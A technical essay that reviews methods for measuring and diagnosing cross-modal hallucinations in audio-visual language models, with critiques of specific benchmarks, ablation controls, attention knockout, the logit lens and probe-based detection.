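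"Wrong modality" means only that the claim would be true of the other input, not that the other input caused the error.

### When the reference is incomplete

The verdict on the music relies on the word "only". One of the human captions for this soundtrack mentions just a boy talking and a baby yelling, which a listener could have written even if music was playing quietly. If that caption were the sole reference, a scorer could not check whether there was music.

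*Omni-Captioner* (2025) describes the same difficulty. A scorer can detect an error in a detail that the reference covers, but when the model mentions something the reference leaves out, the scorer can't reliably tell whether it is invented or correct.

Some judges count every such detail as false. The prompt that Rong and colleagues used for AVHBench captions instructs the judge to treat any detail "absent in the Reference" as a hallucination, even if it is plausible. Under this rule, the helicopter's direction of flight would be a hallucination. Since the references are single sentences, a model that gives a full and accurate description will lose points.

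A lenient judge makes the opposite mistake. Selvakumar and colleagues show two descriptions of the same aerial footage of a Gothic building, one calling it a cathedral in London and the other the Palace of Westminster. At least one must be wrong, but the judge gave them 0.80 and 0.85 for the picture because the reference doesn't name the building.

It is better to mark such claims as uncheckable, report how many there are, and have someone check at least a sample of them by watching and listening to the clip. Using all five AudioCaps captions for a clip also usually covers more of the soundtrack than using only one.

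### Captions that avoid errors by saying little

One sample answer in Kim and colleagues' GAVIE prompt is just "ducks quacking". It contains nothing false, but it leaves out the forest, the clouds and the sun. A measure based only on false claims will favor answers like this.

*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) therefore counts omissions as well. Its judge compares a caption with a list of *N* events and counts those that are missing (*M*), those that the caption describes incorrectly (*I*), and those in the caption that aren't on the list (*H*):

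$$\text{missing rate}=\frac{M}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{I+H}{N}$$

The hallucination rate and the missing rate are both divided by the number of events on the list, not the number of claims in the caption, so short captions tend to have lower hallucination rates. Suppose a clip has 20 events. One caption makes eight claims, six correct and two invented, and another makes 24, 18 correct and six invented. A quarter of the claims are false in both captions, but the hallucination rate is 10% for the first and 30% for the second. Their missing rates are 70% and 10%.

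Published results show the same pattern. *EVA-Cap* (Shi, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model HumanOmniV2 has a hallucination rate of only 12.3% on this test but misses 49.2% of the events. The two rates add up to 61.5%, compared with 34.6% for the paper's own model. *EVA-Cap* used GPT-4.1 as the judge, whereas *Empowering Long-form Omni-modal Understanding with Robust Audio Perception* (2026) kept the original GPT-3.5, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

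The sum is a crude measure too, because it gives a missed event the same weight as an invented one and can fail to count binding errors. If a caption includes a remark but attributes it to the wrong speaker, a judge that only looks for the remark will count it as covered, so Shi and colleagues score the speaker separately.

As models improve, false claims can also rise while omissions fall. *AVSCap* (2026) sorted the errors in 200 cases by hand. Weaker models such as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B mostly left sounds out or failed to connect them with the picture. Gemini 3 Flash left out less, and a larger share of its errors were wrong details or wrong links between sound and picture. A model that starts to mention sounds it used to ignore will get some of them wrong, so its hallucination rate can rise even as its descriptions become more useful. To show this change, a paper should report the share of claims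 that are false, the share of reference events that are missing, and the average number of claims per caption.

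## Removing or damaging one input at a time

To find out whether the picture caused an error such as the helicopter sound in that caption, a tester has to change one of the inputs and see whether the answer changes.

### Four runs of one question

The simplest method is to ask the same model the same question four times: with both the soundtrack and the picture (the joint run), with only the soundtrack (audio-only), with only the picture (video-only), and with neither (text-only). Suppose the question is "Is the dog barking in the audio?" and the dog is silent, so the right answer is "no".

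| Joint | Audio-only | Video-only | Text-only | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model used the soundtrack, and the picture did not mislead it |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | The picture prompted the false bark |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The soundtrack overcomes a prior toward "yes", but not once the picture is added |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The model misheard the soundtrack |
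| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A language prior or yes-bias that neither input overcomes |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model got the right answer from the picture, perhaps from the dog's closed mouth |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The item is too easy, or the model says "no" to everything |

A single clip is weak evidence, because a model that answers by coin flip produces each of these patterns one time in 16. The tester needs many clips, including some in which the dog barks, to identify a model that always answers "yes". Such a model gets all four runs wrong when the dog is silent and all four right when it barks.

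If a question needs both inputs, a model should be right most often when it has both. Sun and colleagues give an example from SVHalluc, the test built on speech in cooking videos. When asked whether the speech describes what is on screen, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 72.5% of the time with both inputs. With only the input it had picked as more relevant, it was right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

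Scoring answers as right or wrong also doesn't show how far each input moved the model. With an open model, the tester can record the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. Suppose the gap is +1.0 with text only, −0.5 with audio only, +2.5 with video only and +1.5 in the joint run. Adding the picture raises the gap by 1.5 if the model has no soundtrack and by 2.0 if it has one. Adding the soundtrack lowers the gap by 1.5 without the picture and by 1.0 with it. The average change for each input is its Shapley value, which is +1.75 for the picture and −1.25 for the soundtrack. These values add up to +0.5, the difference between the joint and text-only runs.

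### What happened when researchers removed an input

In an early comparison of this kind, Kim and colleagues tested models on each AVHBench question with both modalities and with the relevant one alone. PandaGPT's accuracy on questions about what was visible rose from 58.5% to 65.0% when they removed the sound.

| Model | Visible things: joint | Visible things: video-only | Sound: joint | Sound: audio-only |
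|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | 58.5% | 65.0% | 61.3% | 64.1% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 50.3% | 52.6% | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Video-LLaMA | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 58.4% |
| ChatBridge | 52.9% | 56.5% | 32.8% | 52.6% |
| OneLLM | 53.7% | 76.5% | 44.3% | 59.6% |

The largest improvements are the least informative. OneLLM had not been trained on several modalities jointly, so the joint run was a new task for it. ChatBridge's 32.8% is well below chance, probably because many of its replies were unclear.

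PandaGPT's result is easier to interpret. Its "yes" rate on questions about visible things fell from 82.3% to 74.2%, so its hallucination resistance rose from about 26% to 41%, while its perception accuracy fell by only about two points. This is what one would expect if the sound had been prompting false sightings. But when Kim and colleagues removed the picture from the questions about sound, the "yes" rate also fell by eight points. PandaGPT may simply say "yes" less often when it has one input fewer. A text-only run would have helped to settle this, but Kim and colleagues didn't report one. (The "text-only" condition in their paper is a different test, in which the models read written captions of both inputs.)

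Sun and colleagues' results allow the same comparison for more recent models on two benchmarks. The CMM columns cover its visual-dominance questions, which are about sounds, and its audio-dominance questions, which are about visible things. Each cell gives the accuracy in the joint run, then the accuracy in the run with only the modality the model picked as relevant.

| Model | AVHBench, sound | CMM, sound | AVHBench, visible things | CMM, visible things |
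|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 70.8 / 78.2 | 72.3 / 81.0 | 76.1 / 76.5 | 82.3 / 68.0 |
| OmniVinci | 72.2 / 77.7 | 81.0 / 87.8 | 68.8 / 67.6 | 83.8 / 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 73.4 / 81.9 | 70.8 / 81.0 | 80.5 / 79.2 | 85.3 / 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 73.0 / 80.0 | 66.5 / 84.8 | 80.4 / 84.4 | 70.3 / 88.3 |

Removing the picture raised accuracy on questions about sound in all eight comparisons, by 5.5 to 18.3 points. Removing the sound raised accuracy on questions about visible things in three comparisons and lowered it in five. For these models, the picture interfered with questions about sound much more consistently than the reverse. Sound may have helped VideoLLaMA2 recognize what was on screen, since the model lost 14 points on CMM when the sound was removed.

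The answer format may explain part of the difference, since Sun and colleagues used generated text only for the joint run. But it is unlikely to explain why removing an input helped with one type of question and often hurt with the other. The effect still depends on the models and the set-up, since Selvakumar and colleagues saw no such gain on AVHBench's questions about sound.

### Blurring and adding noise

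A tester can also damage an input gradually instead of removing it. In their trials with the silent hammer and the thunder, Leng and colleagues recorded the model's probability of answering "yes" and "no" at each level of blur or noise. As the damage increased, a false "yes" became steadily less likely and a correct "no" more likely.

A gradual change is better evidence than a single comparison. If the probability falls a little with slight blur and further with more, the picture probably influenced the answer. If it drops suddenly with only slight blur, the model may be reacting to the damage itself, for example by tending to say "no" when a video looks odd.

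The skateboard trial partly rules out such a general reaction, because blur pushed the model toward "yes" in that trial. A direct check would be to ask about something in the same clip that the picture doesn't show, such as the birdsong on the hammer clip's soundtrack. If blurring the video also made the model less likely to report the birds, the fall for hammering would be weak evidence that seeing the hammer had affected the model's answer.

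Each trial used only one clip, so anyone repeating the trials should use a few hundred clips, with several levels of damage, and ask the birdsong question or a similar one.

### Right answers that the joint run loses

*Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (October 2026) argues that in many hallucinations the evidence is still available but the model fails to use it. It repeats the questions that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 2.6 got wrong in the joint run, this time with only the relevant modality. The models then answered correctly in 52.9% to 74.4% of the CMM cases and 31.9% to 46.2% of the AVHBench cases, depending on the model and question type.

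These recovery rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. A second run that ignored the clip and flipped a coin would be right half the time, which is more often than the AVHBench figures. The single-modality runs were not necessarily worse than guessing, because they were tested only on questions the model had already got wrong, and two runs of the same model share many of their errors. A second run that always repeated the first answer would have a recovery rate of zero, however good the model was. A recovery rate of 40% means that removing the other modality changed 40% of the wrong answers, but it doesn't show why they changed.

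One reason could be a change in how readily the model says "yes". The published accuracy and F1 imply that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accepted about 99% of the true claims about sound in AVHBench and rejected 36% of the false ones. About 98% of its errors were therefore false acceptances, and a second run that answered "no" to every claim would have "recovered" all of them without using the audio.

The recovery rate also doesn't count right answers that turn wrong when the other modality is removed. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in the joint run, and gets 12 of the other 30 right when given only the relevant modality. The recovery rate is 40%. If only two of the original 70 answers turn wrong, accuracy rises to 80%, and the other modality was probably doing harm. If 12 turn wrong, accuracy stays at 70%, and the model just makes different mistakes in the two runs.

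AVHBench questions have only two possible answers, so when the joint and single-modality runs disagree, exactly one is right. In the paper's AVHBench results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the single-modality run was right in 54.2% of the disagreements about sound and 53.6% of those about visible things. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the figures were 48.6% and 60.4%. Three of the four figures are within five points of an even split, so in those cases the single-modality run lost about as many correct answers as it recovered.

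The case is stronger on CMM. The paper's correction method can change an answer only where the two runs disagree, and it always switches to the single-modality answer. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the runs disagreed on 167 of 800 questions, and the correction added 123 right answers. The single-modality run must therefore have been right in at least 123 of the 167 disagreements, or 74%. The same calculation for MiniCPM-o 2.6 gives at least 111 of 174, or 64%.

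The AVHBench figures need some caution because they don't match the paper's main results. Where MiniCPM-o 2.6's runs disagreed about sound, correction raised accuracy from 51.4% to 59.4%. Even if the runs had disagreed on every question, overall accuracy would have risen by only eight points, but the main results show a rise of 8.9. The researchers may have scored the unmodified model differently in the two places.

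Two controls are missing. One is a text-only run on the questions the model got wrong, which would show how many it gets right with no evidence. The other is a placebo, in which the tester replaces the misleading video with an unrelated one instead of removing it. For example, the video of the silent dog could be swapped for one of an empty street. If the swap recovers as many answers as removal does, the misleading content caused the errors, but if only removal works, the model may just do better with one input.

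Even with both controls, a correct audio-only answer shows only that the model can use the soundtrack when nothing competes with it. In the joint run, the model may have lost the audio information before answering, or kept it but given it too little weight. Telling these two cases apart requires measurements inside the model.

### When every run gives the same answer

An answer can be wrong even when the joint, audio-only and video-only runs all agree on it. Sun and colleagues tested OmniVinci on the 2,405 questions of SVHalluc in November 2026. The three runs agreed on 1,791 questions, and 806 of those answers (45%) were wrong.

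Three independent runs that were each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions would be much more reliable. All three would be right 34.3% of the time and all three wrong 2.7% of the time, so only 7% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. But OmniVinci was right only 50.9% of the time in the joint run, and three independent runs at that accuracy would also be wrong on nearly half of their unanimous answers. How often the runs agreed is more revealing. OmniVinci's runs all matched on 74% of the questions, while independent guesses would all match on about a fifth (a quarter of those with two options and a ninth of those with three).

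They must therefore have had something in common besides evidence. All three runs use the same question and the same language model, with the same biases, and a model that answers "yes" whatever the input will give the same answer in all three. The task scores suggest that this explains much of the agreement. On three of the yes/no tasks, which make up about half of SVHalluc, OmniVinci's joint run scored between 50.0% and 51.1%, as a model would if it nearly always gave the same answer.

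Disagreement between the runs was more informative. The joint run was right in about 239 of the 614 cases (39%) where the runs differed, compared with 55% where they agreed. A tester could use disagreement to select answers for checking, but accepting every answer on which the runs agreed would let through hundreds of errors. OmniVinci was near chance on this test, so a stronger model should have a smaller share of wrong answers among those on which its runs agree. A text-only run would show how much of the agreement comes from the wording alone.

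### How much one word depends on an input

In a longer answer, each claim may rest on different evidence. Rong and colleagues therefore measure dependence one token at a time. For token *y*ᵢ in an answer and modality *m*, they compare the token's probability given the full input *X* with its probability once *m* is gone:

$$\delta_i^{(m)}=\ln\frac{p(y_i\mid y_{<i},X)}{p(y_i\mid y_{<i},X^{-m})}$$

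Here *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the earlier part of the answer. The value is positive if the modality made the token more likely, negative if it made the token less likely, and zero if removing it made no difference.

Suppose the model writes "I can hear a dog barking" and gives "barking" a probability of 0.60 with all the inputs, 0.55 without the audio and 0.05 without the video. The word's dependence on the audio is ln(0.60/0.55), or 0.09, and its dependence on the video is ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48. The video made the word 12 times as likely, while the audio barely changed its probability. Such low dependence on the audio is a warning sign for a claim about sound, even if the dog did bark.

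Rong and colleagues keep the original answer fixed and only recompute the probabilities. If the model wrote a new answer without the video, it might begin "The street is quiet", and there would be no "barking" to compare. Any later difference in the answer could come from the new wording as well as from the missing video.

In the hallucinated answers studied, a fifth of the tokens accounted for 82% of the total dependence. That makes sense, because words such as "a" and "the" follow mostly from grammar. The first third of each answer accounted for about half of the dependence. Once the model has written "I can hear a dog", the word "barking" is likely with or without the clip, so a tester who looks only at that word may miss where the error began.

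Changes in probability are a poor measure of how much a model depends on an input when the model is nearly certain of its answer. If removing the video lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.999 to 0.98, the measured dependence is only about 0.02, although the logit gap between "yes" and "no" shrinks from 6.9 to 3.9. Rong and colleagues therefore also measure how much each modality changes the logit gap between the chosen token and its main alternative.

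A more serious weakness appears when the inputs are redundant. If a dog is visibly and audibly barking, removing the picture may lower the answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.57, and removing the sound may lower it to 0.58. These small drops suggest that the answer hardly depends on either input, but removing both might lower the probability to 0.05. Rong and colleagues estimate the effect of removing all the evidence by adding up the separate effects, rather than by running the model without it. In this example, their method would predict a probability of about 0.55. A text-only run would give the correct figure and require one more pass.

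### Whether a blank input is a fair control

All these tests depend on what the model receives in place of the removed input. The tester can leave the input out, or replace it with silence, a black screen, noise or an unrelated clip. Leaving it out is different from blanking it, because silence or a black screen is still evidence the model can use. Rong and colleagues say they remove a modality but don't specify whether they leave it out or blank it.

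Silence is the clearest example of a replacement that can change the right answer. If the question is "Is the dog barking in the audio?" and the tester replaces the soundtrack with silence, the right answer is "no" for every clip. A model that listens carefully will say "no" each time. If its answers are scored against the original soundtrack, they will be marked right for every clip where the dog was silent and wrong for every clip where it barked. The tester may conclude that the model is guessing "no", when it has described its input correctly.

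A black screen is safer for the same question because it gives no direct information about the sound, but it still isn't neutral. People rarely upload black videos with a normal soundtrack, so the model may have seen few of them in training and may respond unpredictably. The model might also infer from the black screen that nothing is happening.

Leaving the input out avoids false evidence but changes the task in other ways. The sequence becomes shorter, and the question may no longer make sense. A model asked whether a dog is visible "in the video" when there is no video could reasonably answer "no" or point out that the video is missing. Noise keeps the sequence at its original length, but static can sound like rain. An unrelated clip is the most natural input, but its own sights and sounds may create a new conflict.

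A blank input is therefore a reasonable control only for the modality that the question is not about. For the modality that it is about, it is best to try at least two replacements, such as leaving the video out and substituting an unrelated one. If the false "yes" disappears both times, the original picture very probably caused it. If it disappears only with the black screen, the result is specific to black screens and doesn't show that the original picture caused the error.

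### Replacing inputs with conflicting ones

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) replaces inputs instead of blanking them. Its test, OMD-Bench, covers 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder or someone playing a guitar. Each item presents one subject in a video, a sound recording and a written description. The question is about a fact related to the subject, so the model has to recognize a guitar, for example, and then recall that it has six strings. The five options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and one for declining to answer.

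The researchers then replaced none, one, two or all three of the inputs with material about other subjects, which gave eight conditions for each of 255 questions. They made one version of each condition from real recordings and another from AI-generated material, for a total of 4,080 items. They tested ten models. The table shows average accuracy on the AI-generated version when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

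| Inputs that still show the original subject | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text, video and audio | 90.0% |
| Text and video | 89.3% |
| Text and audio | 83.9% |
| Video and audio | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Audio only | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Replacing the text lowered the score by 19.5 points, while replacing the audio lowered it by less than one. People had recognized the subjects from each input 93% to 95% of the time, so unclear recordings don't explain the difference. A written description is the easiest input for a language model to use, so these results don't show how much the same models rely on sound versus pictures when the only text is a question.

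Al Nazi and colleagues also conclude that audio harms most of the models, because its Shapley value is negative in seven of the ten. This goes further than the evidence allows, because the correct answer changes between conditions. When no input shows the original subject, models usually get credit for declining to answer, but when the audio still shows it, they usually have to give the fact. A model that declines in both conditions scores well in the first and badly in the second, which makes the audio look harmful. Gemini 2.0 declines most often, and its score falls from 81.8% in the first condition to 10.2% in the second. It also has the most negative value for audio. VideoLLaMA2 rarely declines, and its value for audio is positive.

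XModBench uses 60,828 questions to test whether a model's answers stay the same when the same content is presented in another modality, such as a written description of a bark instead of a recording. Accuracy in each modality isn't enough to measure this, because a model that gets 70% of the questions right from text and 70% from audio could get anywhere from 40% to 70% right in both. The comparison is fair only if the content is equally easy to recognize in each form, which is why the human recognition rates in OMD-Bench matter.

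OMD-Bench also measures whether models decline to answer when they should. For each item, annotators identified what every input showed and looked up which option it supported. They declined on 97.6% of the items with all three inputs replaced, but only 1.2% of those with two replaced. The table compares their rates with those of five of the models. Confidence is the average probability of the chosen answer. It was calculated differently for the Gemini 2.5 models than for the other three, so it can only be compared within a row.

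| | Declines, two inputs replaced | Declines, all replaced | Confidence, none replaced | Confidence, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.2% | 97.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 81.4% | – | – |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 28.5% | 63.9% | 94.9% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0% | 59.6% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Phi-4 | 10.1% | 18.4% | 91.7% | 72.4% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 93.2% | 72.8% |

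With all three inputs replaced, every model answered too often. VideoLLaMA2 gave a definite answer to 85% of these items. Gemini 2.5 did so less often, but its confidence fell by less than three points while its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%. Accepting only answers above 95% confidence would therefore give a product almost no protection against wrong answers.

Al Nazi and colleagues also count it as an error when a model declines to answer with two inputs replaced. This is more debatable, because the three inputs then usually show three different things and nothing marks one of them as genuine. A careful user might want a model to decline when its evidence conflicts. The annotators could usually find an answer because only one of the things shown matched any of the answer options. With two inputs replaced, removing the options lowered the accuracy of two Qwen3-Omni models from about 66%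 to 6%, which suggests that the models had relied mostly on the options.

Asking the models to reason before answering made most of them decline to answer less often. With all inputs replaced, Gemini 2.0's rate of declining fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. The average confidence of both Qwen3-Omni models rose to 100% in every condition, whether their answers were right or wrong. This may be partly due to how confidence is measured, because once a model has written several sentences in favor of option B, "B" is almost the only token that can follow. A useful confidence score would have to reflect the model's uncertainty before it wrote its reasoning.

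## Looking inside the model for the cause

When a model reports barking from a silent dog and misses the siren, its audio encoder may have lost the sound, or its language model may have had good evidence of it and answered from the picture anyway. To tell these cases apart in an open model, researchers can read the vectors inside the network or block the connections between tokens. Selvakumar and colleagues did both with the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, using the same 500 ordinary and swapped clips as in their caption tests. They repeated some of the experiments on other models.

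### How much attention each input gets

Selvakumar and colleagues averaged the attention weights that the words of the answer gave to the video, the soundtrack and the prompt. The prompt got 60–100% in all layers, although it had the fewest tokens. Audio got 40–50% in layers 0 to 5 and almost nothing after that, while video rose to 20–40% in layers 15 to 30. (These ranges must be rough, because the early shares for prompt and audio already add up to at least 100%.)

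The pattern suggests the later layers don't use the sound, but attention weights can't prove this. A weight measures how much of a token's value vector goes into the average, not whether that vector contains anything useful or changes the answer. When the same team later blocked audio in the last layers, scores for sound on swapped clips fell by up to half, even though audio got almost no attention there.

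The reverse also happens in the same model, where an input can get a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, gave the model four-option questions about people speaking in videos. Attention to video jumped at layer 31, but most of the increase went to a few tokens, usually the first of a frame, with unusually large vectors. Such tokens are called attention sinks because they attract attention without contributing useful information. When the researchers stopped all text tokens from attending to video or audio from layer 31 onward, accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.5%.

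### Reading words from the audio tokens

A tool called the logit lens shows which word an internal vector most resembles. Selvakumar and colleagues took the output matrix *W*, which the model normally uses only after the last layer, and applied it to the vector *h* at every audio token *i* and every layer *l*. They recorded the word with the highest logit:

$$z_i^{\,l}=W\,h_i^{\,l}$$

Many of the words, such as "drill", "engine" and "keyboard", matched the soundtrack. Some were in Chinese, probably because the underlying language model had learned from a lot of Chinese text. Words for the sources of sounds appeared more consistently than words for actions, such as "typing", and details such as "rock music" were rare. Meaningful words appeared mainly in the last five layers.

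A language model then checked how many of the real sounds appeared among the decoded words. On swapped clips, the results were much better than the scores for the written captions:

| Model | Real sounds found among decoded words | Caption score for sound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

This is good evidence that the encoders don't lose most of the sounds. The size of the gap is less certain, because the caption score penalizes invented sounds, while the score for decoded words measures only recall. A clip has many audio tokens, so a correct word can appear among many wrong ones without lowering the score. A useful control would compare the decoded words with the captions of a different clip to show how many matches arise by chance.

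The logit lens also can't show whether the model uses the decoded information. It can miss information that the model stores in a form unlike any single word, so the model may still represent sounds that are missing from the decoded words.

### Blocking sound or picture

Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockout to test what the answer depends on. They blocked attention between the words of the answer and either all the video tokens or all the audio tokens by setting the mask to minus infinity, which reduces those attention weights to zero. They did this in nine neighboring layers at a time, moving the window through the network. The prompt was either "describe what you see" or "describe what you hear". The table gives the approximate relative changes in score where the effect was largest.

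| Clips | Prompt about | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Picture | No clear change | 10% lower |
| Ordinary | Sound | 10% lower | 10% lower |
| Swapped | Picture | No clear change | 40% lower |
| Swapped | Sound | Up to 50% lower | 50% higher |

On ordinary clips, the model can lose one input and still do well, because the other leads to much the same description. On swapped clips, blocking the video in the last layers made the descriptions of sound considerably better, so the information about the soundtrack was still available and the video was interfering with its use.

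In one example, VideoLLaMA was given the clip of a dog chasing a chicken, with keyboard typing as the soundtrack. It originally reported barking. With the video blocked, it reported typing and got a full score for sound, but it also said that the video showed a person typing, an error that blocking had apparently introduced. The judge ignored this error because it was grading only the sound.

Selvakumar and colleagues say that blocking the video raises scores for sound close to those on ordinary clips. But a 50% improvement on the 23% from the caption test would give only about 35%, well below the 60% for ordinary clips. The starting score may have been different in this test, because the prompt asked only about sound.

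They also say that vision actively suppresses audio, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Attention weights must add up to one, so blocking the video automatically gives more weight to everything else, including the soundtrack, and that alone could explain the improvement. A better test would keep the weights the same and replace the content of the video tokens with that of an unrelated clip.

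The main result holds beyond Qwen2.5-Omni, though it varies by model. Blocking the video greatly improved VideoLLaMA 2.1's descriptions of sound on swapped clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less on those clips but also improved on ordinary ones. In that model, information seems to pass from the clip to the answer over more than nine layers.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues dispute the claim that models combine sound and picture mainly in their deep layers. In their tests, information moved from the clip to the question in the middle layers and from the question to the answer in the late layers. Deleting all the video tokens after layer 26 changed accuracy by half a point or less on four tasks about people speaking. They suggest that attention sinks may explain the apparent late-layer integration in captions.

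Sinks could explain the attention pattern, but they explain the knockout results less convincingly, because there the captions themselves changed. The difference between the tasks, which Suharitdamrong and colleagues also mention, is a more likely reason. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so the model can compare them with the clip early on and then only has to produce one letter. A caption needs new content throughout, and the model may return to the clip for each new word. A correction aimed at particular layers may therefore work for captions and fail for multiple-choice questions, or the reverse.

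### Tracing one word to its inputs

Knockout has a further problem, because the model may make up for a missing input by relying more on another. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, avoid this by leaving the inputs in place and dividing a word's logit into parts:

$$\ell = C_{\text{video}}+C_{\text{audio}}+C_{\text{prompt}}+C_{\text{earlier words}}+\text{rest}$$

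Their method keeps the attention weights fixed and works backward through the layers, crediting each part of the logit to the tokens that supplied it. They applied it to nine models, using 25 pairs of clips with swapped soundtracks.

In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, words for the event on screen got an average of 8.3 logit units from the video and 0.2 from the audio. Words for the event on the soundtrack got 0.0 from the video and 5.9 from the audio. Audio also contributed more than video to words for the soundtrack event in the other five models that produced enough of them to analyze, so these models are mostly using the soundtrack when they name the real sound.

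However, the models often leave out the real sound. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned only the visible event in 19 of the 50 swapped clips, only the audible event in 2, and both in 26. The smaller version of video-SALMONN 2 Pro mentioned only the visible event in 39 clips and both events in 2. The prompt asked for the scene and its sounds, so mentioning the visible event isn't an error in itself.

Cascone and colleagues also measured the compensation directly. When they replaced the soundtrack with silence in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio's contribution to words naming the source of a sound fell by 0.66, but the video's rose by 0.69. The total logit hardly changed, so a tester who measured only that would have concluded that the soundtrack didn't matter.

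The method credits the token the model read from, which isn't always where the information came from. An audio token can contain information from earlier video frames, and an earlier word of the answer can contain information from the soundtrack.

### Comparison with a model that takes no audio

Selvakumar and colleagues next looked for the origin of the visual bias. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it heard, then gave the same video, prompt and partial answer to Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its base model and which accepts no audio. At each word they compared the two sets of probabilities, *p* and *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

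$$D=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

This measure is zero when the two models give every word the same probability. The average was 0.4, which the researchers call low, though that is hard to judge without a value for two unrelated models. They also checked how highly the base model ranked each word about sound that the audio-visual model chose. They repeated the comparison with InternOmni, which started from the weights of the vision-language model InternVL.

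| Rank in the base model | Qwen2.5-Omni | InternOmni |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Second or third | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Lower | 14.6% | 10.1% |

In the caption with the made-up helicopter sound, the words about the helicopter were the base model's first choices, but the words about the child's speech, which was audible, were not. The comparison can therefore help identify words that the soundtrack influenced.

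It doesn't show that the model ignored the soundtrack for the other 85% of words. Half of the clips were ordinary, and in those the picture often predicts the sound correctly. The base model also received the answer so far, and after "the sound of a helicopter", a word like "flying" is likely whatever the inputs. Counting only the first word of each sound event in the swapped clips would be more informative.

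Selvakumar and colleagues suggest the bias comes from training dominated by pictures and text. The similarity fits this explanation, especially for InternOmni, but it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on different mixtures of data.

### Which input wins when all three disagree

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, measured the preference of ten models with 1,000 items in which text, image and sound showed three different things. An item might combine the sentence "the bird is squawking" with a picture of a car and a recording of a guitar. The model had to choose which of the three the example was mainly about. Its modality selection rate for *m* is the share of the *N* items in which its choice *ŷ* matched that modality:

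$$\mathrm{MSR}(m)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\hat y_i=\mathrm{option}(m)]$$

A model with no preference would choose the image, text and audio 33% of the time each. Eight of the ten models chose the image more than half the time, including Gemini 3 Flash at 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72%. Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 chose the text 52% of the time. Every model chose the audio less than 21% of the time, and Ming-Lite-Omni chose it only 1% of the time.

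When only text and image were in conflict, all ten models preferred the image, including the two that had preferred text in the three-way test. A model's preference can therefore depend on which inputs conflict. It also depends on how the text is presented. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) found that putting a false caption before questions about sound or picture lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B more than swapping the soundtrack did. Text also had the most influence in OMD-Bench, the test with conflicting inputs described above. Audio had the least influence both there and in Yan and colleagues' test.

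The question of what an example is "mainly about" has no correct answer, so choosing the image isn't a hallucination. A low rate for audio could also mean that the models didn't recognize the sounds, rather than that they preferred something else.

### Detecting hallucinations with a probe

Yan and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at each layer. The probe predicts which modality the model will choose from the vector at the last token of the prompt. They used 3,000 conflict items and kept a tenth for testing. In the first 30% of layers, accuracy was between about 30% and 55%. It rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and fell somewhat in the last layers.

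They used the best layer's probe to detect hallucinations in POPE, AVHBench and AHa-Bench, a test for models that take audio and text. The correct answer to every question was "no", and the score was the probability the probe gave to the misleading inputs. For an AVHBench question about sound, the misleading inputs were the picture and the text. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.50.

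| Model | POPE | AVHBench, sound | AVHBench, visible things | AHa-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Layer-1 probes, all three models | 0.49–0.52 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |

These results are respectable for probes trained without examples of hallucinations, but they are too weak to show whether an individual answer is reliable. Even on POPE, where the probe scored 0.96, its best F1 was 0.54, because only about 2% of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers were hallucinations. At a threshold that caught about half of the hallucinations, about half of the probe's warnings would be false.

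The layer-1 probe is also an easy baseline to beat, since the last token contains very little information about the clip at that layer. The only other baseline was random guessing. A more useful comparison would be with the probability of "yes", which the model already computes.

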